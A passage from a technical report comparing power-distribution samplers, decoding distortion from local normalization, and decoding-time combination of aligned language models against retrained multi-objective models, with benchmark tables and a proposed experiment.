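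An appendix to the distillation paper *Sharpen Without Search* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) works through a two-token example with α = 2. The model's first token is *a* with probability 0.6 and *b* with probability 0.4. After *a*, the next token is *a* with probability 0.9 and *b* with probability 0.1. After *b*, each has probability 0.5.

| Response | Model | Power distribution | Temperature 0.5 |
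|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.54 | 0.777 | 0.684 |
| ab | 0.06 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| ba | 0.20 | 0.107 | 0.154 |
| bb | 0.20 | 0.107 | 0.154 |
| Total starting with b | 0.40 | 0.213 | 0.308 |

Low-temperature sampling weights the first tokens a and b by 0.6² and 0.4². The exact rule also multiplies these weights by V, which is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 after a and 0.5 after b. In this case, KL(q ‖ p*) is only 0.024 nats.

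The difference is much larger for responses of varying length, because every uncertain token lowers a response's probability under p*. Suppose c(h) is 0.8 at every prefix, which is about its value at α = 4 when the model is 95% sure of each token. Suppose also that low-temperature sampling stops with probability 1/300 at each step, so its responses average 300 tokens. Solving the recursion for V shows that the exact rule stops with probability 0.2 at each step, so responses from the power distribution average five tokens.

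### Three samplers

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed sampling from the power distribution to improve a model's reasoning without training it. They call it a common misconception that low-temperature sampling produces this distribution, and their first proposition compares the weights the two methods give to a next token. The power distribution raises the probability of each completion to the power α and then sums the results, whereas low-temperature sampling sums the probabilities first and then raises the total to the power α. Compared with low-temperature sampling, the power distribution therefore favors tokens that lead to a few likely completions over tokens that lead to many unlikely ones. Karan and Du argue that reasoning needs the former, because an attractive early step can commit the model to a line of argument with no good ending.

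The two distributions can be almost disjoint. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in another paper called *Reasoning with Sampling*, state that their total variation distance can be made arbitrarily close to its maximum with only two tokens. For example, suppose a model starts with *b* 90% of the time and *a* 10% of the time. After *a*, the next token is certain, and after *b*, it is one of 1,000 equally likely tokens. At α = 4, low-temperature sampling starts with *b* more than 99.9% of the time, and the power distribution starts with *a* more than 99.9% of the time. The power distribution isn't necessarily right, because if the 1,000 tokens were different wordings of one good answer, it would give that answer little probability only because it can be worded in so many ways.

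Karan and Du sample from the power distribution with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which repeatedly proposes a change to a sample and accepts or rejects it:

1. Extend the response by a block of 192 tokens at temperature 1/α.
2. Pick a random position in the response so far and regenerate everything after it.
3. Accept the new version with a probability that depends on how likely both versions are under the target and under the proposal.
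4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then go on to the next block.

Because the proposals come from low-temperature sampling, the powers of p cancel in step 3, and the acceptance probability reduces to min(1, exp(S(y′) − S(y))), where y′ is the new version. In the two-token case, the chain always accepts a move from a response starting with b to one starting with a, but accepts the reverse move only 61% of the time. Over many steps, this lowers the share of responses starting with b from 0.308 to 0.213.

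Karan and Du estimate that their sampler generates 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Zhou and colleagues point out that it may also revise the wrong places, because a random cut in a long response usually falls after the important decisions. If a model chooses its proof strategy at token 10 of 600, a uniformly random cut falls early enough to revise that choice less than 2% of the time. Zhou and colleagues cut where the model's next-token entropy jumps, and report higher accuracy than with uniform cuts. In most settings, their method also beats the best of several ordinary samples at a matched token budget.

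Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, return to the exact next-token rule. Their main theorem shows that this rule multiplies each low-temperature weight by the sum of p(z | hs)^α over all completions z, which is the continuation value V(hs) for a single model. At the last token this factor is 1, so the exact rule and low-temperature sampling coincide. Ji and colleagues estimate the factor by sampling eight continuations from the model for each of the eight most likely candidate tokens and averaging the continuations' probabilities raised to the power α − 1.

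They illustrate the factor with a model that answers "what is 2 + 2" by guessing 60% of the time and planning 40% of the time. Planning gives the right answer 95% of the time and guessing 55%. At α = 4, low-temperature sampling plans 16.5% of the time. The power distribution plans 55% of the time, because the correct planned response has probability 0.38, more than either guessed response. Ordinary sampling answers correctly 71% of the time, low-temperature sampling 74% and the power distribution 86%. This gain depends on the assumption that the model's most likely response is correct.

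In *Power-SMC*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) draw 64 responses in parallel at temperature 1/α and use sequential Monte Carlo to reweight and resample them, without estimating the future factor. They prove, as Chan and colleagues did for products of different models, that q is the best proposal when each step is judged by itself. The accumulated log weight is again S. To keep the weights from diverging early, they raise the exponent gradually from 1 to 4 over the first 100 tokens.

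Azizi and colleagues compared the methods on MATH500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage each method solved with one final answer per problem.

| Model | Ordinary sampling | Temperature 0.25 | Metropolis–Hastings | Scalable Power Sampling | Power-SMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 70.8 | 71.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 75.8 | 76.1 |
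| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | – | 51.4 |

Lowering the temperature alone delivers between 60% and 73% of the best sampler's gain and costs almost nothing. The samplers add another three to nine points. On these models, Metropolis–Hastings takes 16 to 28 times as long as ordinary sampling and Power-SMC 1.5 to 3.1 times. Scores on other benchmarks are hard to compare between papers. For ordinary sampling from Qwen2.5-7B on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, Karan and Du give 32.9% and Azizi and colleagues 64.0%. (Karan and Du also print identical HumanEval and GPQA scores for the two untrained Qwen models, which looks like a copying error.)

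All of these gains are improvements in accuracy, which need not come from sampling the intended distribution. Ji and colleagues found that a majority vote over 16 answers, which doesn't target the power distribution, solved 78.9% of MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while their sampler solved 75.8%.

### Whether the samplers reach the power distribution

In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (October 2026), Talwar, Nemeth and Moss argue that none of the three samplers gets close to the power distribution with a realistic amount of computation, and that each mainly searches for responses to which the model already assigns high probability.

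With 64 particles and α = 4, the effective sample size of Power-SMC fell from 64 to about 8 within 64 tokens. By the end of generation, repeated resampling had left only 6 distinct prefixes. On one MATH500 question with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Power-SMC's samples had almost the same log-likelihoods at α = 1.5, 2 and 4, although samples from the power distribution should become more likely as α rises.

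We can roughly estimate the bias from the fall in effective sample size. If S is close to normally distributed, a drop from 64 to 8 means that its variance grows by about 2 over 64 tokens, which puts low-temperature sampling about one nat from the power distribution over those tokens. If the variance grows linearly with length, as Talwar and colleagues expect, the gap would be on the order of ten nats for a 600-token solution. The same calculation gave at most about a quarter of a nat for Chan and colleagues' products of two prompts. Ten or 64 particles may be enough when the divergence is small but far too few when it is large.

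Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, a group that overlaps with the Power-SMC team, measured much more even weights. The effective sample size was 56% of the number of particles when untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B drew the candidates, compared with 12.5% in Talwar and colleagues' test. The two groups used different models and procedures, so neither figure shows how well the method works in general. But Azizi and colleagues themselves report that only about 14 of 64 particles typically have surviving descendants after a resampling step, and a long response may go through several such steps.

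The problem with the rollout estimator of Ji and colleagues is the average it takes. Each term is the probability of a continuation, which may be hundreds of tokens long, raised to the power α − 1. Talwar and colleagues say that these terms can differ by hundreds of nats, so the largest one determines the estimate. The sampler then comes close to choosing the candidate whose best rollout has the highest likelihood. Ji and colleagues correct for the bias of a ratio of averages and find that accuracy drops by 4.29% on average without the correction, but no correction can recover likely continuations that are missing from the rollouts.

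Talwar and colleagues also ran the Metropolis–Hastings chain for 400 steps and compared it with a greedy climber that ignores the correction for the proposal. As α rose, the chain behaved more like the climber and stagnated. They attribute this to the ratio of target probabilities far outweighing the proposal term. With Karan and Du's proposal at temperature 1/α, however, most of that ratio cancels, as shown above, leaving the difference in S, so the explanation better fits a proposal at ordinary temperature. A version of the criticism still applies to Karan and Du's sampler, because a chain that compares versions several nats apart in S accepts nearly every increase and rejects nearly every decrease. Karan and Du found that accuracy was fairly stable for α of 2 or more and took this as a sign of robustness, but we would expect the same result if the sampler hardly responds to α.

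To test whether selection alone could explain the gains, Talwar and colleagues ran 16 low-temperature samples in parallel. Every 64 tokens, they kept the four with the highest likelihood and duplicated them. They also tried best-of-N, which finishes N samples and returns the one with the highest average log-probability per token. The table gives percentages on MATH500 first, then on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Power-RLOO is a model they trained to match the power distribution.

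| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini-instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 39.0 / 28.6 | 73.1 / 35.9 | 38.9 / 29.1 |
| Temperature 0.25 | 63.1 / 31.4 | 75.4 / 35.1 | 41.7 / 29.4 |
| Power-SMC | 70.6 / 31.9 | 76.9 / 35.8 | 46.6 / 28.0 |
| Plain best-of-N | 67.2 / 32.2 | 77.0 / 36.5 | 43.8 / 28.7 |
| Best-of-N with resampling | 70.0 / 29.7 | 76.9 / 32.6 | 45.6 / 26.5 |
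| Power-RLOO | collapsed | 78.4 / 41.0 | 43.6 / 29.2 |

On MATH500, choosing the most likely partial responses without importance weights comes within a point of Power-SMC for all three models. On GPQA this method scores below low-temperature sampling for every model, but Power-SMC doesn't reliably beat low-temperature sampling there either. Plain best-of-N trails Power-SMC by about three points on MATH500 for two of the models. Azizi and colleagues also found Power-SMC four to five points ahead of the best of 64 complete samples on MATH500. Discarding weak responses while they are still being written seems to be the most important part of the method.

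### Training a model to match the target

A model trained to match the power distribution can generate from it without a sampler. Talwar and colleagues' Power-RLOO trains such a model with the alignment objective from the background section, using the original model as the reference and β(α − 1) log p(y) as the reward for a response y. The optimum is then the power distribution, an equivalence that Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues credit to Tomihari and Sato (2026). As with any reward, maximizing the objective minimizes KL(π ‖ p*).

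Talwar and colleagues start from the model at temperature 1/α, so a small set of added parameters only has to learn the missing factor, which takes the form log V(hs)/α for each token. They train in stages with α at 1.5, 2, 3 and 4. Because the trained model is an ordinary language model, they can compute its probabilities exactly and track KL(π ‖ p*) − log Z during training. They can't observe log Z, so they can see the model getting closer to p* without knowing how far away it still is.

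On Qwen2.5-7B, the base model without instruction tuning, Power-RLOO collapsed to very short responses, as the five-token calculation above predicts, since the reward is negative and every uncertain token lowers it further. Power-SMC scored 7.5 points above low-temperature sampling with this model. If the true target favours responses too short to solve a problem, this gain can't come from sampling the target accurately. Talwar and colleagues conclude that Power-SMC and best-of-N avoid the collapse because they fail to converge. The training might still have contributed to the collapse, but the arithmetic of the power distribution supports their explanation.

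The results on the two instruction-tuned models are mixed. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Power-RLOO scored higher than any other method, beating low-temperature sampling by 3 points on MATH500 and almost 6 points on GPQA. With Phi-3.5, it was 2 points above low-temperature sampling on MATH500 but 3 points below Power-SMC, and it made no difference on GPQA. Talwar and colleagues used one random seed and call the gains noisy and specific to certain models. They also write that plain best-of-N beats Power-RLOO on GPQA, but their table shows the opposite. A faithful approximation may help when a model already knows the task and how long an answer should be.

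Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues report much larger gains with on-policy power distillation (OPPD). The model being trained writes 16 candidate responses, a frozen copy of the original model scores them against its power distribution, and the resulting weights decide how much each response counts in training. No correct answers are needed. They compare OPPD with distillation that only matches the frozen model's next-token probabilities at temperature 0.25. The comparison is useful here because both methods start from the same model, but one learns from a token-level target and the other from sequence-level weights. The table gives scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500 and GSM8K:

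| Model | Sampled at temperature 1 | Sampled at temperature 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 50.25 / 59.25 | 70.13 / 76.13 |
| Token-level distillation | 62.25 / 74.88 | 68.25 / 74.38 |
| OPPD | 73.25 / 86.50 | 78.50 / 91.13 |

The relevant comparison for this report is between the untrained model at temperature 0.25, which is q, and the OPPD model at temperature 1, which is meant to approximate p*. OPPD scores 3.1 points higher on MATH500, close to the standard error of 2.9 points, and 10.4 points higher on GSM8K. Sampling the OPPD model at temperature 0.25 gives the highest scores, but this sharpens a second time, beyond the α = 4 target.

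The trained model also remains far from the power distribution. To measure how much a model has sharpened, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues fit a line relating its next-token log-probabilities to those of the model it started from. A slope of 1 means no sharpening, and a slope of 4 would match temperature 0.25. In a test with a smaller student, the slope was 2.02 after training on the sequence-level weights alone and 1.14 after token-level distillation. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training reduced the estimated divergence from the power distribution by 21.6%.

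OPPD doesn't collapse, partly because it changes how the weights treat length. When a candidate finishes early, the sampler keeps adding the average per-token loss of the unfinished candidates to its total, so stopping early brings no advantage. This is a sensible fix, but that advantage is part of the target, because it follows directly from raising whole-response probabilities to a power. OPPD therefore shows that a model can learn more from weights computed over whole responses than from next-token probabilities, but not that the exact power distribution is worth sampling.

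### Local normalization distortion and text quality

The same bias affects other ways of choosing tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens at each step, and nucleus (or top-p) sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability reaches p. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. *Local Normalization Distortion and the Thermodynamic Formalism of Decoding Strategies for Large Language Models* (Kempton and Burrell, 2025) compares each method with a version that applies the same rule but normalizes once over complete texts. It defines the distortion of a text as the ratio of its probabilities under the two versions, q(y)/p*(y) in this report's notation.

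In their example, a model continues "The cat sat on" by two words, and a program keeps the two most likely tokens at each step. The four surviving continuations have a total probability of 0.26, and "a fence" accounts for 0.01 of it. Normalizing once over all four gives "a fence" a probability of 0.01/0.26, or about 0.04. Rescaling at each step gives it 0.125, because few other continuations survive after the unlikely word "a".

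The ratio contains an unknown constant, but this cancels between two texts. Kempton and Burrell therefore generated 1,000 pairs of 100-token texts with Llama 2-7B for each setting, starting from the word "The", and compared the distortions within each pair. In this report's notation, they measured |S(y) − S(z)| for two samples. They chose the settings so that the three methods rescale by similar amounts on average. The table gives the median in nats:

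| Top-k | Temperature | Nucleus |
|---|---|---|
| 8.63 (k = 5) | 4.30 (0.91) | 2.39 (p = 0.77) |
| 3.30 (k = 50) | 2.44 (0.95) | 1.07 (p = 0.88) |
| 2.02 (k = 150) | 0.49 (0.99) | 0.27 (p = 0.96) |

At a temperature of 0.91, half of the pairs have relative probabilities that are wrong by a factor of at least 74. Developers often use lower temperatures, for which Kempton and Burrell expect larger distortions. Nucleus sampling distorts least because it keeps roughly the same total probability at each step, whereas the share held by the top k tokens varies widely. This matches the general result that uniform rescaling causes no distortion.

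The quantiles at temperature 0.91 also fit a normal distribution of S with a standard deviation of about 4.5 nats. Half the variance is about 10 nats, which is a very large divergence for a 100-token text and an α of 1.1. This estimate is an extrapolation and is probably specific to open-ended text, where a base model is often unsure of the next word. Kempton and Burrell note that a more certain model would show less distortion.

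They also tested whether the distortion makes text worse. They measured quality by average log-likelihood under the model and diversity by entropy, and generated 15-token samples with top-k and nucleus sampling. To sample from the globally normalized versions, they discarded any text that contained a token outside the allowed sets. At the same entropy, global normalization produced text with higher likelihood. Top-k sampling did worse than nucleus sampling when both were used in their usual form, but the two performed equally well with global normalization. Kempton and Burrell conclude that the distortion entirely explains why top-k does worse on this measure.

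For temperature, they had to rely on a theorem because rejection sampling almost never accepts a text. By this theorem, the globally normalized distribution maximizes entropy plus 1/τ times the average log-likelihood, so it is the best by definition if quality means log-likelihood. Readers may disagree with that measure, and the collapsed responses in Talwar and colleagues' training show what can happen when a sampler follows likelihood too closely. No human judged the texts in this experiment.

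### Applying these results to several aligned models

The bias formula, the missing factor V(hs) and the role of S as a log weight are the same for one sharpened model and for a blend of several, but the size of the bias can differ. When the weights sum to one, S measures only disagreement between the models, and models tuned from one reference agree on most tokens, including many on which each is uncertain. We can therefore infer little about a blend of a helpful and a harmless model from the ten-nat estimates above. The same is true of the gains in accuracy, because most of them come from making the model less random, which is not the purpose of averaging objectives.

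Some of the methods, such as Ji and colleagues' rollouts, may work better on blends than on a single sharpened model. For two equally weighted models, V(hs) is the average of √(π_2(z | hs)/π_1(z | hs)) over completions z written by model 1. If both models are exact optima for rewards with range R, the terms in this average differ by at most a factor of e^(R/β), however long the completions are. When R = β, that factor is less than 3, so a few rollouts would give a usable estimate. For a sharpened model, the terms can differ by hundreds of nats, which makes the estimator fail. The Power-RLOO objective can also be used for blends, with Σ_i w_i log π_i(y) in place of α log p(y). It would give a developer one model for the exact mixture, but it would require a training run for every choice of weights, which decoding-time methods are meant to avoid.

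The length problem returns if the exponents sum to more than one. This can happen when someone adds the logits of two aligned models at full strength without subtracting the reference model's logits, or samples from a blend at a lower temperature. At a temperature of 0.7, the exponents of an averaged blend sum to 1.43. The sequence-level target for those exponents penalizes every token on which the models are uncertain, even when they agree, and it is no longer the optimum for the weighted sum of rewards. Correcting the token-level sampler toward that target could then shorten the responses without making them meet the objectives any better.

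## Reward comparisons: combined decoding against retrained models

Most researchers who combine aligned models at decoding time compare rewards rather than measure how far the token-level product q is from the sequence-level mixture p*. They tune one model per objective, combine the models at several weightings, and use reward models to score the responses from both the combined models and models retrained for each weighting. Finding similar scores does not show that the shortcut is harmless, because the scores depend on several things besides the bias of q, some of which have larger effects than the choice of method.

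### The comparators

Multi-objective reinforcement learning from human feedback (MORLHF) trains a new model for every weighting, using the weighted sum of the rewards and a KL penalty. Multi-objective DPO (MODPO), from Zhou and colleagues, aims to produce the same model without reinforcement learning. Ordinary DPO treats β times the log-ratio between the tuned model and the reference as a reward, and fits it to pairs of preferred and rejected responses. MODPO uses the pairs for one objective and subtracts the weighted rewards for the other objectives inside the loss, so that training optimizes the model for the whole weighted sum.

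In theory, MORLHF and MODPO have the same optimum, which is p* if the single-reward models are exact, so any difference between the two methods comes from training. Zhou and colleagues report that MODPO traded off helpfulness and harmlessness at least as well as MORLHF, using a third of the computation.

Rewarded soups averages the parameters of the single-reward models, which takes less compute than combined decoding. No theorem connects the result to p*, and Shi and colleagues prove that the optimum need not be among the models that averaging can produce. They also tested two T5 models, one tuned for relevance and one for factuality. In the last two layers of one model, they reversed the sign of two matrices that affect the output only through their product. The model's predictions stayed the same, so combining predictions worked as before, but averaging the parameters gave noticeably worse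 results. Beating rewarded soups is therefore weak evidence that q is close to p*.

Researchers usually plot the results with one reward on each axis and one point per weighting. The Pareto frontier consists of the points that no other point beats on every reward. *PARM* (2025), another test-time alignment method, uses two common summary scores. Hypervolume is the size of the region the frontier dominates, and mean inner product is the average weighted sum of the rewards. Neither score includes the KL penalty.

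### Multi-Objective Decoding in 2024

Shi and colleagues compared their decoding method, MOD, with these alternatives on three main tasks. They used greedy decoding and the same generation settings for all methods.

| Task | Single-reward models | Rewards | Test prompts | Result for MOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit Summary | Llama 2 7B, PPO | Summary quality, faithfulness | 2,000 | Frontier generally above those of MORLHF and rewarded soups |
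| Helpful Assistant | Llama 2 7B, PPO | Helpfulness, harmlessness, humor, in pairs | 2,000 | Above rewarded soups for every pair; below MORLHF for harmlessness against humor |
| Safety Alignment | Alpaca 7B, DPO | Helpfulness, harmlessness | 200 | Generally above rewarded soups; slightly below MODPO |

The weightings for Reddit Summary ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The safety models were trained on 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, a dataset with separate labels for which response is better and which is safer.

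Shi and colleagues also combined all three assistant models. MOD's best-known result, a 12.8% improvement over rewarded soups at equal weights, comes from this test. The table gives the scores behind that figure. I calculated the weighted scores of the single-reward models from their three rewards.

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Humor | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOD | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
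| Rewarded soups | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Helpfulness model alone | 1.91 | −1.15 | −0.44 | 0.11 |
| Harmlessness model alone | −0.83 | 1.62 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Humor model alone | −0.11 | 0.45 | 1.64 | 0.65 |

The improvement is from 0.39 to 0.44. However, the humor model alone scores 0.65, and picking one of the three models at random for each response would score 0.41. At all ten mixed weightings that Shi and colleagues tabulate, at least one single-reward model has a higher weighted score than MOD. Rewarded soups also beat MOD at three of the ten, including both weightings in which helpfulness counts most.

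Even the exact mixture p* could have a lower weighted score than a single model, so this doesn't mean that MOD failed. When tuning has shifted the models in different directions, much of it cancels out in the combination, which stays closer to the reference model. Unlike the weighted score, the training objective rewards that closeness.

MOD beat each of its component models in an experiment on HelpSteer, a dataset that rates responses on several qualities. Shi and colleagues tuned Mistral 7B for helpfulness, complexity and verbosity, and deliberately stopped training early to test MOD with imperfect models. At equal weights, MOD averaged 59.5 over five attributes, compared with 59.0 for the best single model and 57.8 for rewarded soups.

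### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

MOD has since become a standard baseline. The most detailed recent comparison is by Kong, Staab and colleagues (2026), whose *Evolutionary Soups* introduces a method for merging models layer by layer. They tuned Llama 2 7B with PPO and tested MOD, rewarded soups and MORLHF on three tasks, again with greedy decoding. Their Beaver task measures helpfulness and safety on 834 test prompts, many of them requests for dangerous information, so the two objectives conflict sharply. Scores are weighted sums of the two rewards, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

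| Weight on helpfulness / safety | MOD | Rewarded soups | MORLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 1 | 0.960 | 0.960 | 0.651 |
| 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.781 | 0.766 | 0.664 |
| 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.593 | 0.555 | 0.737 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.463 | 0.517 | 0.592 |
| 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.566 | 0.586 | 0.600 |
| 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.788 | 0.785 | 0.800 |
| 1 / 0 | 0.984 | 0.984 | 1.000 |
| Mean of all 11 weightings | 0.751 | 0.750 | 0.709 |

MOD has a better average than retraining here but does much worse near equal weights. At 0.5/0.5 it scores below both of the models it combines, each of which scores at least 0.48 at that weighting because the rescaled rewards can't be negative. On the other two tasks, MOD averages 0.670 for summaries, compared with 0.659 for MORLHF, and 0.700 for the assistant, compared with 0.746. The MOD and MORLHF figures come from single runs.

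The rankings also change from paper to paper. *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts* (2025) compares its own method, which routes between experts, with 15 baselines, including MOD, on seven tasks and reports consistently better frontiers. When Kong and colleagues ran that method, its average score was below MOD's on all three of their tasks. Differences in implementation and scoring are therefore about as large as the differences between the methods being compared.

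Few comparisons use sampling. *Swiss-Knife* (2026) runs MOD at temperature 1 with nucleus sampling at 0.95, which is closer to q than greedy decoding. But nucleus sampling adds its own local normalization.

These tasks also provide little evidence about long responses, where the bias can grow largest. Reddit Summary requires one-sentence summaries, and Shi and colleagues capped safety responses at 200 tokens. Such a cap can also hide the length effect, because all truncated responses end up the same length.

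### Why a small gap can hide a large bias

Retraining doesn't reach the optimum, so the retrained model π_w has a shortfall of its own. Its lead over q in regularized reward is therefore

β · [KL(q ‖ p_opt) − KL(π_w ‖ p_opt)]

where p_opt is the true optimum for the weighted rewards. If both models are 2 nats from p_opt, the gap is zero.

The Beaver results show how large the retraining error can be. With all the weight on safety, MOD returns the safety model and MORLHF trains on the safety reward alone, yet MOD scores 0.960 and MORLHF 0.651. The retrained models are also inconsistent at mixed weightings. Kong and colleagues give two summary scores for each model, from which its two rewards can be calculated. Based on those rewards, the model retrained for 0.4/0.6 would score at least 0.67 at equal weights, but the model retrained for equal weights scores only 0.59. Zhou and colleagues warn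 that conflicting objectives make MORLHF's training less stable. Retraining may therefore be least reliable where the single-reward models disagree most, which is also where the bias of q could be largest.

The single-reward models aren't exact optima either. Shi and colleagues trained theirs for only 100 batches. The mixture of the trained models, p*, therefore differs from p_opt, and the bias of q may move q toward p_opt or away from it. A good score for q could come from two errors that partly cancel.

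Unequal penalties are another source of error, since the formula for p* assumes a common β. Kong and colleagues list a starting value for the KL coefficient and a target for the divergence, which suggests that the penalty may have changed during training. If each model i ends up with its own β_i, the product of the models optimizes Σ_i w_i r_i/β_i. With β_1 = 0.1 and β_2 = 0.2, equal weights would count the first reward twice as much as the second.

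Greedy decoding removes most of the information about the distribution. On Beaver, as the weight on safety falls from 1 to 0.7, MOD's scores are 0.960, 0.871, 0.781 and 0.691. These lie almost exactly on a straight line, as they would if the responses stayed the same and only the weights in the score changed. Apparently MOD kept giving the safety model's answers until the weight on helpfulness exceeded 0.3. The probabilities behind those answers must have changed, but greedy decoding can't show this until a different token becomes the most probable. Sampling might have produced different answers at much lower helpfulness weights, and might have done so more or less often than p* would.

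Finally, raw reward does not include the KL penalty. In the earlier three-response example, where β is 1, q had a higher blended reward than p* but a lower regularized reward. The table adds two more models to that example.

| Sampler | Blended reward | KL from the reference | Regularized reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact mixture p* | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| Token-level product q | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
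| Model retrained with β = 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Model tuned for the first reward only | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.34 |

The exact optimum has the lowest blended reward of the four, so a perfectly retrained model would appear 0.08 below q on a plot of rewards.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that higher rewards alone aren't enough, because models can over-optimize them. They couldn't measure the KL divergence from the reference because they used greedy decoding. With sampling, the program already has the probability q gives each token it draws, so estimating the divergence would only require running the reference model as well.

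### Why a large gap can appear without one

The table also shows the opposite case. The model retrained with half the penalty has a blended reward 0.07 higher than q's, but a lower regularized reward. Its blended reward is higher because it moved further from the reference model, not because of any error in q. Zhou and colleagues plot separate frontiers for different values of β, and a fair comparison with combined decoding should also keep them separate. Even with the same nominal settings, models may end up at different distances from the reference if training stops early or adjusts the penalty.

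This may explain why MORLHF beat MOD for harmlessness against humor in the 2024 experiments. The retrained models may instead have simply been better trained. On Kong and colleagues' assistant task, MORLHF leads MOD by 0.046 on average. But when all the weight is on one objective, MORLHF is ahead by 0.042 on one of the three and behind by 0.048 on another. Ordinary variation between training runs could therefore produce a gap of this size.

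Greedy search can also create a gap when q and p* are identical, because it can miss the most likely response.

The gap at equal weights on Beaver (0.463 against 0.592) is the most suspicious one in these results. The objectives conflict, and the combination does worse than either component, as Hunt and colleagues' simulated ant did when it stopped between two targets. The token-level rule may start an answer that suits both models a little and then have no good way to continue. But the exact mixture could also score low here. If one model gives nearly all its probability to refusals and the other to detailed answers, the responses that are reasonably likely under both may be vague ones that score poorly on both reward models. Then p* also has a low blended reward, and correcting the sampler would not help much. The rewards alone cannot distinguish these two explanations.

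### An experiment that would separate the causes

The missing comparison is between q and p* for the same models. It would work as follows:

1. Tune two models from one reference with the same fixed β, and retrain a third on the weighted sum with that β. Repeat with several random seeds.
2. Sample responses from q at temperature 1, without nucleus sampling, and let them finish. Record the rewards, S(y), and the probabilities under all the models.
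3. Correct q with sequential Monte Carlo to approximate samples from p*. Where Z is large enough, check them against exact samples from rejection sampling.
4. Sample from the retrained model in the same way.
5. Score each of the three on the average of Σ_i w_i r_i(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), where π is the distribution that produced the response.

The last step requires the log-probability of each response under the sampler that produced it. For q and the retrained model, sampling already computes this. For p*, it is Σ_i w_i log π_i(y) − log Z, and the correction provides an estimate of Z.

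The score of p* minus the score of q is how much the token-level shortcut loses on the real rewards. The score of the retrained model minus the score of p* is what retraining gains or loses relative to an exact combination of the existing models. The sum of these differences is the gap that published comparisons try to measure. Running greedy decoding on the same models would show how much of the published gap comes from greedy search.

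If the tuned models are imperfect, q may score better than p* on the real rewards, which makes the first difference negative. To measure the bias alone, one can replace each reward with β log(π_i(y)/π_ref(y)), the reward for which model i would be exactly optimal. Under these rewards p* is the optimum, and q falls short of it by β · KL(q ‖ p*).

The prompts should include some on which the models conflict, such as the dangerous requests in BeaverTails, and some that call for long answers. Even then, reward scores may be too noisy to reveal a small bias. With β = 0.1, a divergence of half a nat lowers regularized reward by 0.05, the same as MOD's lead over rewarded soups in the three-objective test. The 0.032-nat divergence in the two-token example would lower it by about 0.003. For differences that small, estimating log Z − E_q[S] directly is more precise, because the reward model's noise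 doesn't affect the estimate.
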